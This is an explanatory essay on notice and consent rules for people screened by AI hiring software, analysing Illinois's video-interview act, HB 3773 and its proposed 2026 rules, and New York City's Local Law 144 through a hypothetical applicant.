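# Notice and consent for people judged by AI screening software

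## What notice and consent are meant to do for a person judged by software

An AI screener is software that scores, ranks, classifies or rejects job applicants from a résumé, a test, a recorded interview or other data. Most employers that use one rent it from a vendor. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, a US professional body, in which the share of organizations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. An earlier survey by the society found that hiring was the most common use.

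Applicants usually cannot see what screening software looks for, and few have any way to dispute the result. Several legislatures have responded with rules on notice and consent. Notice means telling a person that an employer uses, or will use, such software on them, with whatever detail the law requires. Consent means the person agrees to the evaluation before it happens. Illinois, for example, requires it when employers use AI to score video interviews. Both come from privacy law, where American regulators made notice their main tool in the late 1990s.

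The legal scholar Ryan Calo explains in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012) that notice appeals to lawmakers because they fear stifling new technology with outright restrictions, and because they regard notice as cheaper and easier to pass and enforce. People's preferences also differ, so a single fixed standard can look arbitrary. In hiring, a notice rule lets applicants, rather than the legislature, decide which screeners are good enough to use, and applicants need to know something about a screener to make that judgment.

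### One application, from upload to rejection

Suppose a woman applies online for a job as a payroll clerk. She uploads a résumé, fills in a form and perhaps records answers to interview questions. The employer has already set up its screening software with a list of job requirements and rules for who goes forward. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes this arrangement in a reference design for screeners that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The design also specifies who may waive a requirement or approve an exception. This can be a recruiter or administrator but never the applicant, whose text counts only as evidence.

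In a conventional screener, a parser extracts features such as job titles, years of experience and skills from an applicant's file, and another component measures how well they match the posting. Some video tools also analyze facial expressions and tone of voice. A language-model screener can work without a feature list. It receives the posting, the résumé and instructions as text, and returns a verdict. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many organizations use general-purpose models for this without adapting them to the task, and that few studies have measured whether such decisions are valid. Outsiders rarely have a large set of résumés for which they know the correct ranking.

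The form of the verdict can affect how a person is judged. Roy and colleagues ran 210 résumés for 14 jobs through four models, asking for six kinds of output: pass or fail, a grade, a numerical score, a rating for each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranked list. Numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass/fail judgments did. When a model had to choose between two candidates, the order of the résumés in the prompt affected which one it picked, so the clerk could lose a comparison because her file came second.

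When software ranks applicants, the clerk's result also depends on who else applied, so even a complete account of how it treated her own file would not let her predict where she would rank. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) points out that many real recruitment decisions work this way, and includes a test in which a model ranks three freelancers for the same project.

Finally, the employer applies a cut-off. It might reject everyone who scores below 70 out of 100, or have recruiters open only the top 30 files. The clerk scores 66 and receives an automatic rejection email. Blind and low-vision job seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) described rejections that seemed instant and invisible, though they inferred the software's role from the speed.

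An applicant may be unable to get a reason for the decision because none was recorded. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", without explanation. That was a research set-up, but an employer could configure a screener the same way. Asking the model for reasons is only a partial remedy, because Roy and colleagues found that models' justifications often didn't match their decisions.

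No single party sees the whole process. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research and regulation on these tools and found knowledge and control split between applicants, employers and vendors. Products differ, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Step | What the applicant sees | What the employer sees | What the vendor sees |
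|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes in | Her own submission | The submission | The submission, if the vendor hosts the system |
| Software reads the file | Nothing | An extracted profile or summary | How its own software works, though perhaps not the training data of a model it licenses |
| Score | Usually nothing | The score, without the method behind it | The method |
| Cut-off or ranking | Nothing | The cut-off it chose | Often neither the cut-off nor its effects |
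| Rejection | Her own result | Every applicant's result | Often nothing |

Employers and the auditors they hire typically lack direct access to the vendor's working system and training data, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software. Even an employer that wanted to explain the clerk's score of 66 might therefore be unable to.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

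Besides notice and consent, a law might give the clerk an explanation, which is information about how the system makes decisions in general or how it made hers. It might also give her contestability, a practical ability to dispute the decision and have it reviewed and changed. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) uses "contestability" more broadly, for systems that stay open to human intervention from design onward, and distinguishes appeal from recourse. In an appeal, the clerk argues that the decision was faulty, for example because the parser lost three years of her work history. Recourse means changing the inputs to get a different output, for example by taking a bookkeeping course and applying again. An appeal needs human review, which means that someone with the authority to change the result reconsiders it,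 so a recruiter who can only confirm the score is not enough.

Four questions separate laws that help the clerk from laws that merely mention her:

1. Did the person know in time?
2. Could they refuse and still be considered?
3. Did they learn what counted?
4. Could they get the result reviewed and changed?

An applicant who sees "we use AI in recruitment" on a careers page before applying learns that the employer uses AI, but not what criteria it applies. The notice also gives her no way to refuse the screening or have the result reviewed. A consent box gives her a real power to refuse only if the employer will still consider her application when she does.

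### What valid consent requires

Consent can make acceptable what would otherwise be a wrong. The philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this "moral magic", since consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party. In *Murky Consent*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2024) takes up Hurd's phrase and asks when consent has this effect. He considers consent meaningful when it is informed, free of coercion or undue manipulation, and given by someone able to weigh the risks. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people can withdraw it. Ticking a box on a job application makes consent unambiguous, but the other conditions are harder to meet when someone is applying for a job.

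Unequal power makes consent less voluntary. The clerk may need the wages, while the employer can easily move on to the next applicant, so she can be under pressure to agree even if nobody threatens her. Because of this imbalance, European regulators doubt most consent between workers and employers.

Specific consent would let a job applicant accept one use of her data and decline another. She might agree to let software match her qualifications to the posting but not to let it score her face. Take-it-or-leave-it terms remove that option, because a single "I agree" button covers the parser, the video analysis and whatever else the vendor has bundled in.

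It is even harder to inform people when nobody can explain the criteria used to judge them. The clerk cannot evaluate a scoring method that the vendor keeps secret and the employer has never seen. Solove argues that even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data, so a longer form would not solve the problem.

Withdrawing consent usually affects only what happens afterward. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite studies in which résumé screeners handled about one file per second. By the time the clerk has second thoughts, the software has scored her and she may already have received a rejection. Withdrawing then would not get her application read, though it might get her data deleted.

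### What an agreement proves

The clerk's agreement may reveal little about her view of the software. Suppose she has a 3% chance of an offer if a person reads her file, a 2% chance if the tool scores it, and no chance if she refuses the tool. She agrees because 2% is better than nothing. The employer can then point to her ticked box as evidence that she accepts the software.

She still agrees if the tool is far worse and cuts her chance of an offer to 0.1%. A thousand people with the same odds would all consent to either tool. Together they can expect about 20 offers under the first and one under the second, compared with about 30 under human readers. The consent rate is 100% for both tools, so it can't be used to distinguish a mediocre screener from a terrible one.

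The reason is visible in the condition for agreeing. Let *a* be her chance of an offer if she agrees and *r* her chance if she refuses. Let *V* be what the job is worth to her and *c* what the evaluation costs her in time and discomfort. She agrees when

(*a* − *r*) × *V* > *c*.

It does not include her 3% chance with a human reader. If the job is worth $10,000 more to her than her next best option, and an hour of tests costs her the equivalent of $5, then when *r* is zero she will accept any tool that leaves her more than a 0.05% chance of getting the job.

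If refusal leads to a human reader, *r* is 3%, and she turns down both the 2% tool and the 0.1% tool. She agrees only to a tool that improves on 3% by enough to be worth her trouble. Her agreement now shows that she preferred the software to a decent alternative. An employer could also learn from a high rate of refusal.

This works only if the applicant knows her odds, at least roughly, and the human route is genuine. If she believes the tool gives her a 4% chance when it gives her 2%, she will agree to it and lose a third of the 3% chance she would have had with a human reader. If recruiters leave the files of people who refuse until last, and her chance after refusing falls to 0.5%, she is better off accepting the tool's 2%. Sharma and Molamohammadi list opting out among the powers applicants have, but add that applicants don't know its consequences.

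Even so, she is not foolish to tick the box, because two percent is better than zero. A law that voided her agreement would help her only if the employer then had someone read the file. If the employer instead closed the posting after the first fifty applications, she might be worse off. The arithmetic is a reason to stop treating her agreement as proof that the tool is acceptable. Whether the tool should be allowed is a separate question that requires evidence about the tool.

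### What notice can do without consent

The philosopher Daniel Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019) that notice can still be valuable even if consent proves little. People who consent usually give up rights, so they need a deep understanding of what they are agreeing to, but many other useful actions require much less understanding. Susser was writing about privacy policies, but his argument also fits hiring fairly well, because an applicant who knows that software will assess her can do several things about it.

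Advance notice lets a person ask for a disability accommodation. Some blind and low-vision job seekers have been judged by visual standards they could not fully detect. Someone who learns beforehand that a video tool scores eye contact can request another format, and disability law may oblige the employer to provide one. Notice can also help people prepare. One participant in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated video interviews, received an email beforehand that mentioned a "standard interview procedure" and gave set-up tips, but included nothing about what the system would assess. Another participant wanted just a basic outline of what counted, including non-verbal cues.

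Notice also helps after a rejection. Susser draws on the legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument that automated decisions about welfare benefits deprive people of due process partly because nobody tells them that a decision is under way. Similarly, a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has little reason to suspect a parsing error or a biased model, and so little reason to complain or see a lawyer. Notice that arrives with the rejection is early enough for a complaint, but an applicant needs it before the assessment if she is to prepare or ask for an accommodation.

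She can also apply elsewhere. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. *Null Compliance* describes New York's law as resting partly on the theory that informed job seekers will avoid bad tools and that employers and vendors will respond by offering fairer ones. This requires enough employers without such tools for people to apply to instead. AI use in personnel departments rose by 17 percentage points in a year, so the number of those employers is probably shrinking.

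Notices can benefit applicants who don't read them. Regulators, journalists and advocacy groups can read them on applicants' behalf, and have the expertise to spot anything odd. Writing a notice can also change an employer's practices. Susser cites Peter Swire's study of US banks, which had to send customers annual privacy notices under a 1999 law. To draft the notices, many banks investigated for the first time how they shared data, and many then dropped or changed practices they had discovered. An employer that has to state what its screening software assesses must at least ask the vendor.

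This is a good case, but Susser intends notice to supplement substantive rules that already block the worst practices, and warns that careless use of notice can give powerful firms moral cover. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer King found in 2008 that most Californian adults believed that having a privacy policy meant real limits on what a company could do with their data. An applicant could just as easily take "we use an AI assessment tool" to mean that somebody has checked the tool.

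### What privacy research found

Privacy scholars have watched notice and consent in operation for decades, and most are unimpressed. The best-known figure, on reading time, comes from *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008), which measured the policies of 75 popular websites. The median policy ran to 2,514 words, or about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. The paper estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. (The paper's conclusion gives about 201 hours, but its inputs imply 244.) It valued that time at $781 billion a year nationally, compared with an online advertising market of about $21 billion.

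Skimming policies would also take too long. McDonald and Cranor had 212 people search a policy for specific facts, and dropped 44 outliers. Answering a single basic question took about six minutes, which comes to 154 hours a year.

The burden of reading notices mostly doesn't carry over to hiring. An applicant who sends a hundred applications and spends ten minutes on each notice needs under 17 hours, which is tedious but possible, and she has more at stake than someone browsing a website. The real difficulty is whether the reading helps her. If she learns from each notice only that software may assist in evaluation, and refusing consent always ends the application, reading all hundred won't change what she does.

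Usability problems carry over more directly. Solove describes a dilemma in which accurate notices are too long to read and shorter ones are too vague to help. Calo reports that tables, icons and labels improved understanding only marginally, even among people who looked at them. Solove also cites research by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, which found that putting an "I agree" box next to contract terms raised readership by only 1%.

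Design can also push people to consent. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that trick users into choices, and California law now defines them as designs that substantially subvert or impair a user's autonomy or choice. A consent box that is already ticked is a simple example. In a job application, the equivalent might be a large "Continue" button beside a faint link for requesting another kind of assessment, with a warning that the alternative "may delay your application". The applicant can still formally choose either option, but the employer controls how they are presented.

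*Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2012) sets out a structural problem behind these practical complaints. People decide about their data one transaction at a time, but much of the harm comes from what many organizations do with it together. In hiring, if many employers rent the same screener, a quirk that leads one of them to reject the clerk may lead all of them to reject her, and she could not discover this from any one consent form.

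*Murky Consent* proposes a compromise that treats most privacy consent as a weak, revocable license. In return, the organization that obtains it would owe duties such as loyalty and avoiding unreasonable risk. Solove does not argue that the law should decide for people instead, since that would deny them choice even more directly. He limits his argument to privacy and is thinking of everyday consumer dealings, where people can often do without the product. That makes it easier to defend extending the argument to job applications, because a salary is harder to go without than an app.

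Calo draws a more hopeful lesson from the same failures, arguing that regulators have tested only a narrow range of notices, nearly all of them text. *Against Notice Skepticism* suggests studying notices that work through experience, including ones that show a person what a company has done with her data. The payroll clerk, for example, could be shown the profile the parser had extracted from her résumé, so she could spot the three missing years before the software scored it.

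## Illinois: consent to AI-scored video interviews, and notice of other AI

Illinois has two laws on AI in hiring. The *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2020, requires consent, but only for software that analyzes recorded video interviews. An amendment to the state's civil rights statute, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers almost any use of AI in employment decisions but requires only notice.

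The video act applies when an employer asks applicants for a position in Illinois to record interviews and then uses AI to analyze the recordings. If the payroll clerk only uploads a résumé, the act does not cover her, even if software screens it. The act probably does not cover live video calls either, because its duties concern videos that applicants record and submit.

### What the Senate took out of the bill

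State Representative Jaime Andrade introduced the bill in February 2019. In the House, Representative Flowers objected that it would help employers more than applicants. According to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*, Flowers argued that the bill gave employers consent to use AI in hiring and told Andrade, "You're giving them a way out." Andrade called the bill a first step and replied that companies were already making decisions with AI. The House passed the bill overwhelmingly.

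Flowers's objection anticipates Susser's warning that notice can give powerful firms moral cover. Andrade's reply is also fair, since without the bill employers could have gone on scoring videos without telling anyone. How much the bill improved on that depended on its details, and the Senate weakened several of them. The House text, as the Illinois General Assembly printed it, required paperwork at each step. In May 2019 Senator Iris Martinez filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 2557* (2019), which removed most of it. The official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019) confirms the main changes:

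| Subject | House version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Form of notice | In writing | Any form |
| What the notice concerns | Analysis of facial expressions | Analysis of the video interview |
| Explanation | An information sheet on "what characteristics" the AI uses | "Information" on "what general types of characteristics" it uses |
| Form of consent | Written | Any form |
| Deletion of videos | Required without a request | Required only if the applicant asks |

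One of these changes helped applicants. Under the House wording, an employer whose software scored only voice or word choice could have argued that it owed no notice because the software did not analyze faces. The enacted wording covers anything the software takes from the recording.

The other changes made the act harder to enforce. An employer can now explain its software over the telephone and take a spoken "yes" as consent. Interview platforms usually show the explanation and ask for consent on a screen, so a written record will often exist, but the employer or its vendor holds it. An applicant who says she never saw an explanation may have no document to support her claim.

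### What employers must do

An employer must do three things before it asks an applicant for a video. It must notify her that it may use AI to analyze the interview and consider her fitness for the job, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain her consent.

The notice comes early enough for the applicant to prepare or to ask for a disability accommodation. It usually comes too late to affect whether she applies, since most employers invite people to interview after they apply. It can also be vague. A statement that AI "may" analyze her interview is accurate even if a recruiter watches every recording, so she can receive a proper notice and still not know whether software scored her.

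The duty to explain is the most unusual part of the act, and the least clear. The Society for Human Resource Management's *Illinois Employers Must Comply Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* pointed out before the act took effect that it does not specify how much information is enough. Suppose a tool bases 60% of its score on word choice, 25% on speaking pace and 15% on tone of voice, and rewards answers that repeat terms from the job posting. An employer might describe this as "software that uses machine learning to assess your language and voice". Language and voice are general types of characteristics, so the description arguably satisfies the duty to disclose those types. An applicant with a stammer would know from it to ask for another format. The clerk, who has no stammer, could do little with it before the interview and could not use it to check her score afterward.

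The act could be read more strictly. It requires the employer to explain how the AI works as well as what characteristics it uses, and "it uses machine learning" hardly explains how the AI works. But the act sets no standard for an adequate explanation, and an employer that rents its software may know little beyond what is in the vendor's marketing material.

Consent extends only to evaluation "as described in the information provided". If the employer describes an analysis of language and then scores facial expressions, it has gone beyond what the applicant agreed to. This gives employers a reason to keep the description broad, so that the consent covers more kinds of evaluation. The act does not stop an employer from offering the whole evaluation on take-it-or-leave-it terms.

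An employer may share the recording only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant. The Senate added the words "or technology", which make it clear that a software vendor can receive the video. The act does not address whether the vendor may use the recording to train its models.

An applicant can ask the employer to delete her interviews without giving a reason. The employer must then do so within 30 days and instruct everyone who received copies to delete theirs, including electronic backups. The recipients must comply. But the act mentions only the videos, not transcripts, ratings or scores, so the clerk could have her recording erased while her score of 66 stays on file.

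Deletion could hurt an applicant who suspects discrimination, because the recording may be her best evidence. Existing state rules, reprinted in the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), require employers to keep application materials for a year. Once an employer receives formal notice of a discrimination charge, it must also preserve all related evidence until the case ends. The video act does not explain how its 30-day deletion deadline fits with these rules. An applicant considering a complaint would be wise to file it before requesting deletion.

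### What the act leaves out

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2023) has a title and four short sections in the 2023 edition of the state code, none of which defines artificial intelligence. SHRM noted that the term had no settled legal meaning and that it was unclear whether machine learning alone would count. A vendor whose product counts keywords in a transcript and applies fixed weights could argue that the product is a formula rather than AI. The 2026 law defines AI, but only for the employment article of the Human Rights Act, so the definition doesn't automatically apply to the video act.

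The act sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. Under a later amendment, the state's commerce department receives some data but gets no power to investigate or fine employers. The act also doesn't mention a private right of action, which would let affected people sue without waiting for an agency. Courts sometimes infer such a right when a statute doesn't state one, and SHRM listed the question as open.

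General web searches found no fine, prosecution or judgment under the video act. This is weak evidence about lawsuits, since a case that ended without publicity might appear only in court dockets. But it is consistent with the act's text, which does not assign any public body to bring cases or state a sum that an applicant can recover. Illinois's biometric privacy law does let individuals sue, and applicants used it to sue the video-interview company HireVue.

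### Refusing the software and staying in the running

Under the video act, an employer "may not use artificial intelligence to evaluate applicants who have not consented". The act does not require the employer to offer those applicants a human interview, or to evaluate them at all. *Limits on AI Job Interviews*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, incorrectly reports that employers must provide an alternative without AI to applicants who opt out.

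Suppose the clerk declines the AI analysis. The employer could have a recruiter watch her video, interview her by telephone, or close her file. All three options comply with the act because none uses AI to evaluate an applicant who did not consent. Fisher Phillips' *New Privacy Protections Introduced in Illinois*, a law firm's summary of the bill, likewise advises that employers "do not need to consider applicants who refuse to consent". The summary does not fully match the enacted act, since it still lists the information sheet and written consent that the Senate removed, but the enacted text supports its advice on refusal.

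The ban on using AI without consent still stops an employer from noting an applicant's refusal and running the software anyway. Read by itself, the ban might even protect her from more than video analysis, because it refers to using AI "to evaluate applicants" and does not mention the recording. An employer that then ranked her résumé with a language model could be in breach. But the surrounding section deals only with video interviews, so a court might well confine the ban to them.

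When an applicant refuses to have AI score her video interview, an Illinois employer may either have a person review her application or reject her, and doesn't have to disclose which it has chosen. An applicant who can't find out whether she will be rejected for refusing has a good reason to agree, so a high consent rate in Illinois would be poor evidence that applicants think the tools are fair.

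The right to another format under disability law comes from outside the act, and it doesn't help someone who simply distrusts the software.

### The missing demographic reports

Since January 1, 2022, the video act has also imposed a reporting duty on employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must record the race and ethnicity of applicants who get an in-person interview, those who don't, and those who are hired, and send the figures to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by December 31 each year. By the following July 1, the department must report to the governor and the legislature whether the data show racial bias.

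No employer reported any data in the first three years. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (2023) told legislators that it had received none for the year ending in November 2022. Its director, Richards (2024), reported the same for the following year, and the department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) records none for the year after that. The catalogue entry for the department's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) describes the reporting duty but not whether any employer reported data.

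These empty reports do not prove that employers broke the law. The duty excludes most employers because it applies only to those that rely "solely" on AI. If a recruiter glances at the scores before sending invitations, the employer can say it did not rely on AI alone, even if the recruiter follows the software every time. The duty also depends on an in-person interview, so an employer whose next stage is another video call may be exempt. Some employers may have stopped using video analysis, never heard of the duty, or ignored it. No one can tell from the department's reports which of these explanations apply, because the department does not know how many employers the duty covers.

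Even if every employer had complied, the duty would have had limits. It covers race and ethnicity but not sex, age or disability, although disability is an obvious concern when software scores faces and voices. The resulting report is for politicians, and rejected applicants get nothing directly. Still, the figures could have helped applicants who suspected discrimination, because they need to know how the screener treated other people and employers seldom volunteer that information.

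### The 2026 law and discriminatory effects

Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the newer law, *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773), in August 2024. It adds certain uses of AI to the list of civil rights violations in the Illinois Human Rights Act. It defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition includes generative AI, so the law covers an employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot. It generally applies to anyone with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year, and it covers employment decisions from recruitment to dismissal, including promotion and discipline.

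Its first rule forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination based on a protected class, such as race, sex or disability, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Suppose a résumé screener advances 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 equally qualified Black applicants because it favors sports and colleges more common among the white applicants. The rule concerns this outcome, even if the employer did not know about the preference. The text does not specify how large a difference must be, or whether an employer can defend one by showing that its criteria predict job performance.

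The same paragraph forbids employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. In a segregated city, a rule that favors nearby zip codes can sort applicants by race even if the employer never records anyone's race.

Applicants have far better means of enforcing this law than the video act. The Illinois Human Rights Commission and the state's Department of Human Rights enforce it, according to *Cracking the Code*, a lawyer's presentation on the commission's website (Kays, 2026). Employees and applicants can file a charge with the state and afterward sue on their own. Remedies can include back pay, compensation for emotional harm and legal fees.

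A discriminatory effect is hard for the clerk to prove because she sees only her own rejection. To show that the screener disadvantages women or older applicants, she needs results for many people, and HB 3773 does not require employers to calculate or publish them. An investigation or lawsuit may eventually produce the data, but she must first have enough suspicion to start one. The law's second rule, on notice, therefore matters a good deal to enforcing its first, on discriminatory effects.

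### Does an "employee" include an applicant?

HB 3773 makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to fail to notify "an employee" that it is using AI for the purposes the first rule describes. The notice requirement does not mention job applicants, an omission that Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) pointed out when the bill passed.

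The argument for excluding job applicants starts with the Human Rights Act's definition of an employee, which lists people who perform services for pay, apprentices, and applicants for apprenticeships, but not applicants for jobs. In the Act's provisions on pregnancy accommodations, legislators wrote "job applicant or employee". A court could conclude from this difference that they meant "employee" alone to exclude job applicants.

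There is a good argument that the duty to give notice also extends to job applicants. The rule covers AI in recruitment and hiring, and the people whom employers recruit and hire are mostly not yet employees. Telling only existing staff about a résumé screener would miss nearly all the people it screens. The definition of "employee" also leaves some room for this reading. The statute defines what artificial intelligence "means" but lists only what an employee "includes", and such a list need not be complete.

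Specialists have generally read the law as covering applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) and the law firm Seyfarth both describe it that way. This is probably the better reading, because the notice rule would otherwise achieve little in hiring. But the reading is still an inference, and an applicant who receives no notice would have to defend it in her complaint.

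The ban on discriminatory effects has the same gap, since it also refers to employees. But an older part of the statute forbids employers to "refuse to hire" anyone on the basis of unlawful discrimination, which clearly covers applicants. There is no similar older rule that entitles applicants to notice of AI.

The reference to the first rule's "purposes" causes a second problem, because that rule describes AI that discriminates. Read literally, the law might require notice only when an employer's AI discriminates, and no employer would send that notice. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, came close to this reading in describing the law as requiring notice when employers use AI in employment decisions "for the purpose of discrimination" (NFIB, 2025). Legislators almost certainly meant all uses of AI in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions,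 but they left the state's Department of Human Rights to make that clear.

### The rules proposed in May 2026

HB 3773 requires the department to write rules on when employers must give notice, how early, and how. The department discussed a draft with interested groups in December 2025, when NFIB complained of unreasonable burdens on small firms. The department published a formal proposal on May 15, 2026.

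The proposal would have resolved both problems in the text. It required employers to notify employees, "including prospective employees", whether or not the AI had a discriminatory purpose or effect. An employer that had not given notice could not use AI in the decision.

It would also have set a low threshold for what counts as using AI. An employer uses an AI system whenever the system's output "influences or facilitates" an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice. An Illinois recruiter who reads every file but first asks a chatbot for summaries would have to disclose the chatbot. The department's other examples include searching résumés for particular terms, testing applicants with games, analyzing voices in interviews and aiming job advertisements at chosen groups. New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and covers only tools that substantially assist or replace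 human discretion.

The proposal has exceptions for ordinary software such as spreadsheets and spellcheckers, for AI features that the employer doesn't use in employment decisions, and for uses "merely incidental" to a decision. The last exception could be hard to apply. Writing the job posting with AI is exempt, and summarizing résumés is plainly covered. A tool that orders applications for a recruiter who intends to read them all is harder to classify, though the order can affect which ones the recruiter reads before running out of time. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) read the definitions as broad enough to cover AI that plays only a peripheral role.

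Each notice would contain six items:

1. The system's developer, and its product name and vendor where these exist.
2. The employment decision that it influences or facilitates.
3. Its purpose, including the categories of personal information it collects or processes.
4. The types of jobs for which the employer will use it.
5. A contact person for questions.
6. The right to request a reasonable accommodation, and how to request one.

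Applicants would see this notice in the job posting. Employers would also have to put it in any handbook, on any physical notice board, and on any website or intranet where they normally post such notices, with a prominent link from the homepage. Current employees would receive it every year and within 30 days of the employer adopting a new or substantially updated system. The notice would have to be in plain language, accessible to people with disabilities, and available in the languages the employer's workforce commonly speaks.

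The job description might then have included a notice like this: "We use HireSort, made by Example Software, to help select applicants for office and accounting jobs. It scores résumés against preset criteria, using your work history, education and skills. Contact the personnel office with questions or to request an accommodation." The clerk would have known about the software and its name before applying, which is earlier than the video act requires. If HireSort had already rejected her at four other companies, she could link those rejections to the same software, and a lawyer or journalist could look for other people with the same experience.

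The clerk still would not know what the preset criteria were. The phrase "score resumes relative to preset criteria" comes from the department's examples of how to state a purpose, so an employer could presumably copy it without adding detail. Under the proposal, employers need not disclose trade secrets in this part of the notice. This means vendors don't have to publish their scoring methods, but it also makes it easy to withhold the criteria, the information the clerk would most want.

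Employers would have had to keep their AI notices and records of their AI use for three years, which might have helped investigators more than applicants. An earlier draft, which Kays outlined in April, set the period at four years and required each notice to quote the statute's ban on discrimination. The May version applied to third parties that exercise control over employment decisions on an employer's behalf, and Seyfarth warned that technology vendors might be included. A vendor that only supplies scores could argue that the employer controls the decision.

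NFIB had a point about the burden, since a bakery with three employees would have to include the same six items in its notice as a national retailer. The department expected the costs to be insubstantial, and writing the notice mostly involves copying facts about a product. Finding those facts may take longer. An employer would have to ask which of its recruiting systems contain AI and what data they process, much as the banks in Swire's study had to ask about their own data sharing.

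### The postponement

On June 2, 18 days after making the proposal, the department postponed the whole process and canceled the public hearing scheduled for June 10. It had invited comments until June 29. According to Seyfarth, the department wanted more time to work with other state agencies. The firm calls the move both a postponement and a temporary withdrawal. As of Seyfarth's June 8 account, the department had set no new dates.

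The proposed rules therefore had no legal force, but HB 3773 remained in effect. Employers had to give notice without official guidance on what to include or when to give it. A cautious employer could follow the May proposal anyway, as Seyfarth suggested. Another could put "we use AI in employment decisions" in its staff handbook and argue that it had notified its employees, as the statute requires. The clerk, who has no access to the handbook, would not see that notice.

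### Both laws and the four questions

If an employer scores both her résumé and her video interview, the clerk has different rights over each score:

| Question | Video act | HB 3773 as enacted | Rules proposed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she know in time? | Yes, before the interview | Uncertain, since the law names only employees and sets no deadline | Yes, in the job posting |
| Could she refuse and still be considered? | She can refuse the AI, but the employer can then reject her | No right to refuse | No right to refuse, though she can request an accommodation |
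| Did she learn what counted? | General types of characteristics | No | The system's purpose and categories of data, without the criteria |
| Could she get the result reviewed and changed? | No | Only by alleging a legal violation such as discrimination | No addition beyond a contact person for questions |

The last row matters most if the software made a mistake. Suppose the parser drops three years of the clerk's experience because she saved her résumé in two columns. If the error has nothing to do with her race, sex or any other protected characteristic, the ban on discriminatory effects doesn't help her. The video act doesn't cover résumés. Under the proposed rules she could have written to the contact person, who might have looked at her file again but would have had no duty to, and perhaps no authority to change the result.

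## New York City's notice rule and how many employers followed it

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers less software than the 2026 Illinois law but is more specific about what employers must tell applicants and when. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), meaning software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgment in screening people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses an AEDT must notify applicants and publish a summary of a yearly bias audit, in which an independent auditor compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Researchers who looked for the notices four months into enforcement found very few.

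### What the notice has to include

The employer must tell an applicant that an AEDT will assess her, and which "job qualifications and characteristics" it will use. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* notes that neither the law nor the city's rules prescribe any wording. The notice can therefore be vague, although the requirement sounds more demanding than the Illinois video act's, which covers only "general types of characteristics". An employer could write, "Our automated tool assesses work experience, education and skills." The payroll clerk would still not know that the software looks for five years of payroll work, or that the employer rejects everyone who scores below 70. The notice doesn't have to name the product either, so she could not connect rejections from several employers to the same software. The rules proposed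 in Illinois would have let her do this.

The clerk may also have to ask what type of data the employer collects for the tool, where the data comes from, and how long the employer keeps it. The source could matter a good deal to an applicant who assumes that the software read only her résumé, when it also read her social media profiles. If the employer's website does not give these facts, the employer has 30 days to answer a written request. The employer can score the clerk ten business days, or about two weeks, after emailing her the notice, so even if she writes on the day she receives it, the answer may arrive two weeks after her rejection.

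The city's rule appears to go further than the law on this point. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer "must" post these facts on its website, along with instructions for written requests. Read literally, the rule would leave applicants little reason to request them in writing. An employer can withhold the information if disclosing it would break a law or interfere with a law-enforcement investigation, but it then has to explain why. Neither the law nor the rule mentions trade secrets as a reason for withholding it.

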